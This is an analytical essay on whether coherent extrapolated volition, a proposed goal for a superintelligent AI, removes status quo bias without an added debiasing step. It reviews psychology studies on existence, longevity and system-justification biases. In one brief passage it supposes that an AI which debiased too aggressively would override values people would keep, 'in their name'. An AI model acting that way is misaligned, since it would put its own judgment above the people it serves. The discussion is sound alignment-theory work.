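# Does coherent extrapolated volition correct for status quo bias without a separate debiasing step?

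## What the proposal says and what the question is

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about the goal that programmers should give a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such a machine should predict what humanity would want after certain improvements to people's knowledge, thinking and character, and act on the wishes on which people would then largely agree. It would do this instead of following people's actual requests or a moral code written by its programmers. The paper does not cover how to build a machine that reliably pursues this goal.

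The proposal relies on predicting what people would want because the programmers may be wrong about morality. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page in an online reference work, illustrates the danger with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Tarleton (2010), in a report also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the same motive for building a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection instead of programming in one moral theory.

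People today presumably hold some convictions that will look as odd as the Greek one, and a few of these may rest on little more than familiarity. People tend to judge a thing good because it exists, because it has lasted, or because it is part of the system they live under. CEV might remove these tendencies on its own, or it might carry them into its result unless the designers specify their removal.

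### Decisions, volitions and the initial dynamic

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he wants the diamond, would have picked B had he known where it was, and will predictably later wish he had. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him.

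Extrapolation gets from the decision to the volition by starting with a model of the person's present mind and predicting what the person would want after specified improvements. With the boxes, this step is short and easy to miss. It is much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and we ask what he would want an AI's code to look like. He would need to learn facts, whole disciplines and new skills, and to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. By the end he would have rejected many of the beliefs he grew up with, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise him. This second case is harder and more useful for the question of status quo bias. A fact about a box can clearly change which box Fred chooses, but it is much less clear whether years of learning would loosen his attachment to the customs of his home or give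 him better arguments for them.

Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation procedure a dynamic. In principle, it approximates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into an actual mind, had the person think for a year, and checked their opinions after fifty more years of growing up. The programmers write the initial dynamic, which only has to work well enough to find out what procedure people would rather have in its place. It may then rewrite or replace itself, perhaps with something that doesn't extrapolate anyone's volition.

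So an error in the first version need not be permanent. But the people who would have to recognise it are the ones the first version has extrapolated, and they may miss it if they still have the bias.

### The eight clauses

The definition is a single sentence, which Yudkowsky introduces as poetry and then explains phrase by phrase. It has eight conditions, or clauses.

- "Knew more": the prediction supplies true information that the person lacks, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
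- "Thought faster": the person gets more time and more mental power. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": second-order wishes count, meaning wishes about one's own wishes or character. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who does not hate, Steve's death is no part of Fred's volition.
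- "Had grown up farther together": the prediction includes the influence people have on one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if humanity's course depends on choices that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI acts where extrapolated wishes agree. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a firm preference in 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and confused one in 60 per cent.
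- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires and traits count that the person would want to have counted.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure may revise or replace itself.

None of the eight clauses in the definition refers to bias, so if the definition corrects for status quo bias, it must do so indirectly. More knowledge or longer thought might remove the bias. People might wish they were free of it, or at least not want it counted, or they might talk one another out of it.

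Yudkowsky declared the text obsolete when he published it, because he had realized that he was confusing CEV as a first procedure for finding out what people want with CEV as a description of a world they might like to live in. This mainly undermined his rules about how much agreement an action requires, which he now feared would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He kept the eight clauses, but added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

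He did not abandon the proposal. Arbital restates it as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It also warns that CEV is far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI. A companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, lists three directions of improvement: more knowledge, more arguments considered and more self-knowledge. None of these corresponds to growing up together.

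This version gives self-knowledge a more prominent place than the 2004 version did, and illustrates it with an example that bears on bias. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. If his motive were habit instead of bitterness, the example would be an argument that self-knowledge also removes status quo bias. The substitution is not entirely fair, though, because most people are ashamed to learn that they acted from bitterness, and fewer are ashamed to learn that they acted from habit.

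### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also offers three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly, and calls them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can know or compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, the wish would become obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

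If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

These safeguards might not catch status quo bias. A wish to keep things as they are is easy to predict, so it produces little spread. Its distance from the present person is also very short, and often zero. The bias is hard to detect as muddle because it is nearly the opposite of the banana example. The person in that example is dissatisfied with either outcome, while someone with a strong status quo bias would be content with either, provided it was already in place. This preference is inconsistent in a sense, because it depends on where the person happened to start, but the person never has a complaint that would reveal the inconsistency. If a population shared the bias, the extrapolation would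 produce a clear and confident answer, and the safeguards against a chaotic extrapolation would not be triggered.

### The biases in question

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state, not because of its merits. The term covers several narrower tendencies. *Status Quo Bias in Users Information Systems (IS) Adoption and Continuance Intentions* (2022), a review of why people stay with the software they know, takes its definitions of two of them from the psychologists Eidelman and Crandall. Existence bias is treating something's existence as evidence that it is good, and longevity bias is treating the length of time it has existed as evidence that it is good. A third tendency, system justification, is a proposed motive to see the social, economic and political arrangements one lives under as fair and legitimate.

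A parent may think it is right for school to start at eight because it already does (existence bias), because it did in her grandmother's time (longevity bias), or because she assumes the authorities who set the hour must have been fair to everyone (system justification). Another parent may want to keep the eight o'clock start because she has arranged her job around it. This is a practical reason, not a bias, but the two parents would vote the same way on the timetable.

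### What the clauses would have to do

CEV faces the same difficulty at a larger scale. Yudkowsky cites ageing as a background rule of the present world, under which people weaken, sicken, slowly lose neurons and die as time passes. It strikes him as the opposite of what he would choose. A woman might disagree and think a natural lifespan is the proper one. Extrapolating her volition has three possible results. She may drop the view because it rested on false beliefs about what longer lives would be like. She may keep it although nothing supports it except that people have always aged, in which case an error has survived. Or she may keep it because she cares about something that a limited life protects, such as each generation making way for the next, and would care about it even if people had always lived for five hundred years.

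If she still wants people to age after learning more and thinking longer, the AI receives the same report whether or not she is mistaken. Outsiders disagree about such cases too. *Terminal Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that members treat biases as terminal values, things worth wanting for their own sake. In his critique *CEV*, Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, lists the wish to keep nature free from human interference among the values he wants excluded. He expects some of these values to fade as people learn what they imply, and others to last. A conservationist would be unlikely to agree that the ones that last are mistakes.

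The question is whether the clauses, without any instruction that names the bias, would remove people's preferences for existing things when those preferences are errors and keep them when people value them on reflection. The clauses fail if they remove too little or too much.

Removing too little status quo bias would defeat one of the proposal's stated aims. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to run far enough ahead to find the moment when people realise with horror that some common practice is a crime, though it now seems to them, as slavery once did, "a normal and harmless institution". His candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. But existence bias, longevity bias and system justification make a practice look normal and harmless. If they survive the extrapolation, they will do the most damage in the cases it is meant to catch, and the extrapolated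 people will approve of the result. An AI that removed too much, treating every attachment to an old language or a familiar landscape as a defect, would override things people would have gone on valuing, and would do so in their name.

Searches of the literature turned up no work that argues this exact question directly, but two related works address part of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and methods for removing cognitive biases from a person's feedback as separate routes to an idealised target, but leaves open whether CEV includes such debiasing. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would avoid the question by training AI to fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, because they think human preferences are too flawed to aim at.

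Those who keep CEV as the target can take one of two positions, the first being that its clauses are enough to correct status quo bias. Yudkowsky clearly leans this way in general. He writes that if a moral argument is so evident that any open-minded hearer must accept it, the initial dynamic would produce it on the next round, and such cases should not need special code. To defend this position for status quo bias, one has to show that every mistaken part of the bias depends on something the clauses change. Correcting facts may not be enough. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes Yudkowsky's extrapolation as error correction, which works out what a person's will would be if the person perfectly understood reality. On that reading, extrapolation removes the misinformed parts of the will but leaves any bias that involves no misinformation.

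A more promising possibility is that extrapolation corrects status quo bias by revealing where a preference came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped some human values without regard to whether they are correct. In their model case, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you have lost your grounds for holding it. Dale and Saad point out that people, as they are or in some idealised form, could prefer to take such discoveries into account, and that an AI aligned with their preferences would then have to do so too. Similarly, an extrapolated person might learn that she likes an arrangement only because it was there first, and give that preference less weight. However, Dale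 and Saad write only that people *could* prefer to take such discoveries into account, while the claim that the clauses suffice requires that they *would*.

The other position is that CEV needs a separate debiasing step, an instruction that the designers add to the extrapolation to find and remove a named bias. Its defenders can cite Yudkowsky's remark that an extrapolation has to start from the current self. He also allows that different initial definitions may lead to different stable endpoints, meaning sets of values that their holders would choose not to revise. A person who starts out trusting what exists might therefore still trust it at her endpoint. The defenders must show more than that some preference for existing things outlasts all eight clauses, because a value would outlast them too. They must also show that the surviving preference is an error by some standard other than the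 designers' taste, and that the designers could write an instruction that removes it without removing other preferences. Yudkowsky warned against this sort of tinkering, and the defenders must answer his objections too.

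## What makes people favour what already exists

Whether the clauses can remove status quo bias depends on what causes it. A mother who favours an eight o'clock school start because she thinks someone once tested it against nine o'clock may change her mind when she learns that nobody did. If she favours it because she can't bear to think that the authorities run her children's lives arbitrarily, the same fact may only annoy her. Psychologists have proposed about a dozen causes since the late 1980s, and their experiments only partly distinguish between them.

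### Choosing whatever is already in place

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments on status quo bias in 1988, giving each participant one of several versions of the same decision. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) later reused one of their questions, in which a highway safety commission has to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. The neutral version lists four splits, one of which is 70 per cent for cars and 30 for roads. In another version, the commission already spends 70 per cent on cars, and the options are to keep the present amounts or to move 10, 20 or 40 per cent to roads. The four outcomes are the same in both versions, so someone who cares only about the final split has no reason to answer differently.

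Across the six questions with four options each, people chose 17 of the 24 options most often when that option was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when another option was the status quo. Johnson and colleagues (1993) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue and could give some of it up for a lower premium, and 75 per cent kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started without the full right and could buy it, but only 20 per cent did.

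The 1988 experiments were rather small. Xiao and colleagues calculate that, for the options they re-examined, the original study had an average 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants recruited online, and found the bias in three. In the budget question, the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the status quo as when it was an alternative. The bias also appeared in a choice between job offers from colleges, where it was larger than in 1988, and more weakly in a choice between investments. The fourth question was about the colour of a car the participant had ordered. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found the bias for every colour, but the new experiments did not consistently find it for any.

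The effect was weakest in the car scenario, where the current option had the fewest advantages apart from being current. As Xiao and colleagues point out, you only have to tell the dealer to change the colour, and you know exactly what you will get. Changing colleges means leaving a town and a set of friends for colleagues you have never met. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude such difficulties from their scenarios, but participants could still imagine some. In the budget question, they could also have assumed that the commission had good reasons for its present split. Some of what the 1988 experiments measured may therefore be ordinary caution, which isn't a bias in the sense that matters here.

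Caution probably doesn't explain all of it. The best-known further explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose job A pays £5,000 a year more than job B, but job B has a shorter commute, which you value at exactly £5,000. You should be indifferent between them. But if losses count double and you have job A, the pay you would lose by moving feels like £10,000, while the shorter commute is still worth only £5,000, so you stay. If you have job B, losing the shorter commute outweighs the extra pay in the same way, so you stay there too. Regret also favours staying, because in many situations people regret a bad result more when they acted to bring it about than when they did nothing. Repeated exposure may add to this, since people tend to like things more after seeing them often.

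### Judging things better because they exist or are old

Loss aversion applies to choices, but people also favour existing things when they have no choice to make. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), the social psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported five experiments on this. Participants rated an existing state of affairs more highly than an alternative. They found a shape more attractive the more common the experimenters said it was. Imagining an event made it seem more likely to them, and they then judged it more favourably. The effect also extended to how things tasted.

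The same three psychologists published five more studies in 2010, on age. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?*, a summary of the work, explains how each study was designed to rule out an explanation that an earlier one had left open. In the first study, participants rated two possible degree requirements. The experimenters chose at random which one to describe as already in force, and varied how long it had supposedly been there. Participants liked the existing requirement more the longer it had been in place. But this study involved a possible change, so loss aversion could have produced the result.

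The second study involved no choice. According to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students at the University of Maine read a short essay on acupuncture, identical except that it gave the treatment's age as 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years. The older the treatment was said to be, the more readily students agreed with statements such as "acupuncture is a good technique". Their judgement could still be a sensible inference, because a treatment that has lasted 2,000 years has had more time to fail and fall out of use.

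The researchers therefore turned to things whose quality should not depend on survival. They showed 29 students at the University of Arkansas a reproduction of *Moon Landscape*, a little-known painting by Max Beckmann, with a line at the top of the questionnaire dating it to either 1905 or 2005. Students who read the earlier date found it more pleasing. In another study, participants rated a live oak tree as more beautiful when they believed it was older. Participants in both studies might still have reasoned that people keep old paintings and spare old trees because they are good.

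In the last study, everyone ate the same brand of chocolate. Half the participants believed it had been on the market for 3 years and half believed 73 years, and the second group liked it more. When asked to explain their ratings, participants mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody spontaneously mentioned the brand's age or what other people thought of it. Those who believed the brand was older said taste had mattered more to their rating, but the supposed age didn't affect any of the other reasons.

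These designs do not fully rule out rational inference. A single bite is weak evidence, and if brands that survive for 73 years tend to be good, it makes sense to rate an old brand slightly higher after an uncertain taste. An abstract painting from 1905 would have been remarkably early, and a student who knew this could reasonably admire it more. The sample of 29 people is also small. The successful replications of Samuelson and Zeckhauser do not help much with these doubts, because they tested choices between labelled options, not judgements of the same object at different stated ages.

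The chocolate study is still a useful model of the difficulty for CEV. As far as its participants could tell, the chocolate tasted better. They did not reason that an old brand must be good, an inference they could have retracted. An AI that extrapolated a participant's volition from her stated reasons would find a preference for a flavour. It would have to examine how she judged the flavour to discover that her belief about the brand's age had influenced her.

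Favouring what already exists is more dangerous when it is a social practice. Eidelman and his colleagues suggest that age could make practices such as torture seem more legitimate, and Crandall and others had already reported in 2009 that presenting torture as the status quo increased support for it.

### From "typical" to "good"

None of this explains why people treat something's existence as a reason to favour it. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences*, trace the mistake to an earlier step, when people explain to themselves why something is common.

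Their main example is the custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day. If you ask why people give roses, you will probably think of how roses look and smell. These are inherent facts, meaning roughly that a rose would be a different object if they changed. Facts about history and trade come to mind less easily, so quick explanations tend to leave them out. But the custom owes more to sellers' need for a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder Februaries. People who explain the custom by the beauty of roses are likely to feel that it could hardly have been otherwise, and may then conclude that people ought to give roses. That conclusion is less tempting to people who know about the imports, because they can see that another flower could easily have been used.

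To test this, Tworek and Cimpian first gave 122 American adults six neutral passages about common habits, such as eating pizza (94 per cent of Americans) and driving to work (88 per cent). Participants rated on a nine-point scale whether these things were good or should be so. They also rated inherent explanations of other customs, such as that toothpaste contains mint because the tingling makes a mouth feel clean. The more they agreed with the explanations, the more they approved of the habits. The correlation was a modest 0.30, but it persisted when the researchers controlled for education, intelligence, political views and belief that the world is just.

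To check whether some people simply agree with whatever they read, a second study of 112 adults compared typical behaviour with atypical behaviour, such as giving sweaters on Valentine's Day. People who favoured inherent explanations approved more of the typical behaviour, but not of the atypical. A preregistered replication with 168 people found the same difference. The result also held after controlling for how reflectively people solve trick problems, so it isn't just a sign of careless thinking in general. It seems to depend on a large gap in how common the behaviours are, since it did not appear in another study where the gap was smaller.

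Correlations can't show that the explanations cause the approval, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 267 adults. About half rated strongly worded statements that traced customs to marketing or historical accident, such as the claim that books and paper are rectangular only by chance. The rest rated plain descriptions of the same customs. Both groups then judged pizza, driving to work and the other habits from the first study. Average approval was 5.45 in the first group and 5.78 in the second.

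A similar experiment worked with 48 children aged four to seven. They were less inclined to think that brides should wear white after hearing that an important queen once did and everyone copied her than after hearing that white is really bright. Across all the customs, their approval averaged 0.66 with historical explanations and 0.74 with inherent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the historical explanations made the customs seem easier to change.

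These experiments give some support to the view that the clauses are enough. Dale and Saad argued only that people could choose to discount a value after learning where it came from, but participants here became less approving of a custom after hearing about its origins, without being asked to discount anything. However, they learned the origin of the custom, not of their own liking for it. The effects were also small. Adults moved by a third of a point on a nine-point scale, and some of the approval that remained was surely deserved, because people enjoy pizza. The exercise also made adults generally more suspicious of their first explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of their result came from the historical information. The children's experiment is less open to this problem because it changed only the explanation of the custom that the child was about to judge.

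### A motive to see the system as fair

The explanations so far treat the bias as a by-product of how people handle information. System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, adds a motive. According to the theory, people want to think well of the social order they live under, as well as of themselves and their groups, partly because it is unpleasant to depend on arrangements they believe are unjust. The most distinctive cases are people whom those arrangements harm. A poor man who says that the distribution of wealth is fair does not advance his own interests or those of other poor people, so the theory attributes his view to the wish to think well of the social order.

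In four experiments, Aaron Kay and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of this motive by giving some participants more reason to want their system to be legitimate. They then asked about existing arrangements, including the distribution of political power, public funding, and the unequal numbers of men and women in politics and business. Participants with the stronger motive were more inclined to see these arrangements as the way things should be. In the last experiment, they also thought less of people who acted against them.

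Supporters of the theory list several conditions that bring out the motive, including a threat to the system (such as a foreigner's criticism), dependence on the system, and the belief that one can't leave it. The last condition makes an especially good test. Suppose a woman learns that emigrating from her country will soon become harder. If she then becomes more satisfied with the present proportion of women in its parliament, new evidence about parliament cannot be the cause, because the news had no bearing on whether that proportion is right.

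The psychologists Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears doubt that a separate motive is needed to explain this support. They argue that people in a disadvantaged group may support the system because they identify with the larger nation and defend it as they would any group they belong to. They may also hope that their own group will rise under the existing rules. The poor man might then support the system out of patriotism, or because he expects his children to be rich.

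Jost and other defenders of system justification theory reply that self-interest and group loyalty operate alongside the motive to justify the system and do not replace it. The loyalty explanation works well for experiments in which a country is criticised, because the criticism also insults its people. It works less well for experiments on dependence and inescapability, which involve no insult. But people who are stuck in a country may also start to identify with it more, so these experiments do not settle the matter either.

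Another possible motive concerns the person's own past. Xiao and colleagues connect status quo bias with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. People remember the reasons for their past decisions better than the reasons against them, and sometimes invent reasons afterwards. A man who has gone along with an arrangement for thirty years may call it fair because he would otherwise have to ask why he did so.

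It matters for CEV which account is correct. The hope that one's group will rise is an expectation about the future, so an AI that knew more could tell the poor man whether his hope was realistic. A wish to live under a fair system involves no prediction that information could refute. Loyalty to a nation differs from both because many people would be proud to find it among their motives.

### Who shows the bias

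These tendencies vary in strength from person to person, and in some people they are reversed. Shockley, Rosen and Rios (2016), in *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases*, divided people by how willing they were to accept change. In two studies, those who resisted change gave higher ratings to things that were common or long-standing, as expected from the earlier experiments, while those who accepted change gave such things lower ratings. They also reanalysed older data and found that the preference for a long-standing practice appeared among the more Republican Americans.

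If this is right, people may err in both directions even if they prefer old things on average. Someone who values a painting less because it is old has no better reason than someone who values it more for its age. A debiasing step that targeted only status quo bias would correct the second person but not the first, and so would bias the result towards novelty.

The different tendencies also seem to occur together. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications of Longevity Bias for Explaining, Evaluating, and Responding to Social Inequality*, measured how far people accept the assumption that long-standing things are better. Those who accepted it more were more likely to explain inequality by intrinsic causes and to regard it as legitimate, and they were less motivated to change it. This fits the example of the roses well, because people who explain poverty by what poor people are like have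 already disregarded its history. But the study only compares people, so we can't tell from it whether favouring long-standing things leads to these explanations or the other way round.

### Four kinds of cause

Xiao and colleagues sort the causes of status quo bias into rational and non-rational ones. For CEV, it is more useful to sort them by what would have to change in a person for the preference to disappear. This classification, which none of these psychologists uses, gives four kinds of cause: a false belief, a mental shortcut, a motive, and an attachment that the person may endorse.

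The most common false belief is that whatever has lasted must have passed a test. Sometimes it has, since a chocolate that nobody likes will not stay on sale for 73 years. But doctors practised bloodletting for some two thousand years, which showed mainly that nobody had made a proper comparison. The "knew more" clause should correct this belief. An AI that knew the history of a practice could tell it to the extrapolated person, including whether anyone had ever tried an alternative. If she approved of the practice only because she thought it had survived a fair contest, she should stop approving once she learns that it had not.

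A shortcut is harder to correct with facts than a false belief, because it produces a new mistake each time someone uses it. A woman who learns the truth about roses may still think that toothpaste has mint in it because mint is the natural flavour for teeth. The people who ate the chocolate also relied on a shortcut, and so does anyone who automatically counts a loss double. The clause "thought faster" is relevant here because it gives the person time and mental power to look beyond her first explanation. It should help to the extent that people use shortcuts because they are short of time and mental power, and experiments on low-effort thinking bear on whether that is the reason. Inherent explanation also belongs partly with false beliefs, because each quick explanation leaves a particular error that a fact can correct.

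When people favour what exists because of a motive, the clauses "knew more" and "thought faster" could make the bias worse. A man who needs to believe that the authorities are fair can use an extra year of thought to find arguments that they are, and more knowledge gives him more material. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" might help. If the man wished to be free of his need to see the system as fair, the extrapolation would remove it, like Fred's hatred of Steve. But he may have no such wish, and then the clause gives the AI no reason to remove the need.

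Attachments are different because they may not need correcting. Samuelson and Zeckhauser described a small German town that had to move because of a mining project. The authorities offered to build a new town at their own expense and gave the residents several plans. The residents chose one much like the old town, whose layout had grown up over centuries. Xiao and colleagues present this as a preference for the status quo over a more useful alternative, since the old layout was unlikely to be efficient in modern times. But people want more from a town than efficiency. A resident could learn everything about town planning, think about it for years, and still want to walk the same crooked streets as her grandmother. Some philosophers defend this sort of conservatism as a reasonable way of valuing things. If she would want her love of the old streets to count, the clause "extrapolated as we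 wish that extrapolated" should protect it.

One preference can have several of these causes at once. The mother who defends the eight o'clock start may believe that someone tested it, find it natural because it is familiar, and want the authorities to be fair. Correcting her belief would leave the other two causes in place, and she might not notice that her support had lost one of its reasons. The cause of a preference can also change over time. The German residents may first have come to like their streets just because they saw them every day, which is clearly a shortcut, and later have come to love them in a way they would defend. Learning how the liking began would not tell them whether they should give it up.

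## Knowing more: which parts of the bias are mistakes of fact

Under the "knew more" clause, the AI adds a missing fact to its model of a person without changing how the person judges. When Yudkowsky's Fred learns which box holds the diamond, he still wants the diamond, so he chooses the other box.

Suppose the shops in a small town close on Wednesday afternoons. A resident supports the rule because he believes the council once tried several arrangements and this one worked best. In fact, the rule exists because a mayor in the 1920s wanted to play cricket on Wednesdays, and nobody has reviewed it since. When the AI adds this to its model of the resident, his support should fall without the AI having to tell him to distrust old rules, because he thinks a rule earns support by working better than the alternatives, and he now knows that nobody compared this one with any.

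His neighbour has always known about the cricket. She supports the rule anyway, because she thinks changing it requires a strong reason and keeping it does not. She may well be biased, but she has no false belief for the AI to replace, so the story about the mayor doesn't change what she wants.

More knowledge can also support an existing arrangement. The AI might know that shopkeepers use the free afternoon to look after elderly relatives whom nobody else would visit. With that knowledge, the resident would replace a bad reason for the rule with a good one. An instruction to discount old arrangements would count against the rule whether or not the rule did any good.

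### A higher bar for change

The neighbour's attitude seems to be common. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, asked 137 American undergraduates how many credit hours a degree should require in a student's main subject. Some read that the requirement was 32 hours and might rise to 38. Others read that it was 38 and might fall to 32. Neither change would affect current students. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how much each figure would need strong reasons, or several reasons, to justify it. The average rating was 6.36 when a figure was a change and 5.34 when it was already the requirement.

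The students did not think the existing requirement was better. They gave much the same answers about which requirement was good, right and the way things ought to be, whichever one was in force. An AI that asked only which requirement they preferred would therefore have found no status quo bias, although the existing requirement had a clear advantage in any decision about changing it. Preference still played some part, since students who favoured the existing requirement more strongly also tended to demand more of the alternative.

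A third group considered a new degree programme that had no requirement yet. Their average was 5.56, close to the average for an existing requirement. This suggests that people hold changes to a higher standard, rather than holding what exists to a lower one. But the comparison is imperfect, because the third group read that other programmes at the university already used both figures. Blanchar and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have seen both as existing practice.

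The higher bar also appeared in two more studies, one on a city election and one on a billboard law. Across seven samples totaling 535 people, the gap between the two standards averaged 0.69 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, most of the samples were small, and all the participants were students in the United States. But the average includes every sample the researchers collected, so it can't be the result of leaving out failures.

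A higher bar for change isn't always a mistake, because change takes effort and an existing rule may have survived because somebody examined it. Blanchar and colleagues think much of their result comes from people assuming that what exists has already passed some scrutiny, while the alternative still has to be justified. If they are right, part of the higher bar rests on a belief about history, which the "knew more" clause can correct. A student who learns that a registrar copied the 32 hours from another university has no reason to treat the figure as already examined. Her demand for extra reasons should fall to the extent that it depended on that belief.

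### Searching for evidence and weighing it

People who demand more of an alternative also look into it more closely. In the election study, 111 students read about two city council candidates, one of whom the researchers had randomly chosen as the incumbent. Each student could choose five questions to have answered from a list of twelve, six about each candidate. For each candidate, some questions invited favourable answers and others unfavourable ones. On average, students chose 2.88 questions about the challenger and 2.12 about the incumbent.

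They mostly asked about the challenger, rather than looking for good news about the incumbent and bad news about the challenger. In five samples with 285 people, the preference for questions about the alternative was large (1.17 standard deviations), while the tendency to choose flattering questions about the status quo was practically zero (0.03). The students seem to have examined the challenger thoroughly and accepted the incumbent with little checking. It is less clear that the higher standard for the challenger caused this. Blanchar and colleagues write that students who set a higher standard for him asked more about him, but the correlation in their table has the opposite sign.

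A one-sided search can mislead even someone who asks fair questions. If both candidates' economic plans have the same weakness, a voter who investigates only the challenger's plan will find it there and think the incumbent's plan doesn't have it.

In the billboard study, 130 students received evidence without having to look for it. They read that their city either allowed or banned billboards, and then saw the results of a supposed investigation in eight categories. The evidence favoured the existing law by four categories to two for some students, favoured the alternative by the same margin for others, and was tied at three each for the rest. The other two categories were neutral. Students then rated how well the evidence justified keeping the law and how well it justified changing it.

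| Evidence | Justifies keeping the law | Justifies changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the existing law, 4 to 2 | 6.23 | 4.19 |
| Tied, 3 to 3 | 5.95 | 4.95 |
| Favours the alternative, 4 to 2 | 4.89 | 5.28 |

Students seemed to treat tied evidence as favouring whichever law was in place. They thought a margin of four to two clearly justified keeping a law, but when the same margin favoured change, they thought the case for changing was about as good as the case for keeping. The small difference between the two in the last row could easily be chance. The evidence still had some effect on their final preferences, which leaned towards the existing law when the evidence was tied or supported that law, but not when it supported the alternative. This overall pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

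Complete information would end the one-sided search, because the AI would already know the answers to all twelve questions. Whether it would also remove the higher bar depends largely on what people want when they set one. Some may want certainty, which complete information would provide. A juror who insists on proof beyond reasonable doubt would convict at once if she had seen the crime herself, and someone who fears the unknown effects of a change would lose that fear if she knew them all.

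Other people may want the alternative to be better by some margin. Suppose a nine o'clock school start is slightly better for children than an eight o'clock start, but a parent would change the hour only for a large improvement. If she learns how small the improvement is, she will be more confident in keeping eight o'clock. She could defend a margin that covers the trouble of changing everyone's timetable. But the AI would also know about that trouble and could include it in the comparison, and then adding a margin for it would count it twice. We can't tell from the students' answers which demand they were making, because "strong reasons" could mean certain reasons or weighty ones.

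Evidence can also be complete but mixed. A city might know exactly how much money billboards would bring in and how much they would spoil the view, and still have to weigh one against the other. If an extrapolated person resolves such cases in favour of whatever law is in place, as the students did, learning more facts won't change that.

Blanchar and colleagues suggest that people with deep knowledge of a subject may be an exception to the higher bar, but they did not test this. Comparing experts with beginners would come closer than any of their studies to showing what the clause would do.

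### Learning about one's own bias

The AI can also supply facts about the neighbour herself. For example, she might hold a change to a higher standard than the existing rule only because the rule already exists. If she knew this, she might lower that standard.

Ordinary people do not readily accept this kind of information. The "bias blind spot" is the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. For *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed eight common biases and how strongly the average American did. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Another group compared themselves with their classmates and also rated themselves less biased, though by a smaller margin.

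A follow-up experiment resembles the "knew more" clause more closely, because the participants learned a fact about a bias just after showing it. The 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way, and the researchers asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too favourable, while 63 per cent said the ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest.

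The basic finding is solid. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original experiments in three preregistered studies with 969 people and found the blind spot again. Status quo bias was not among the eight biases in the 2002 survey, but Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested a more similar bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action worse than an equally harmful failure to act. On a seven-point scale, participants rated this tendency at 4.61 in other people and 4.34 in themselves, on average. This was one of the smaller gaps among the fourteen biases tested, so people may be less blind to status quo bias than to, for example, their habit of taking credit for success.

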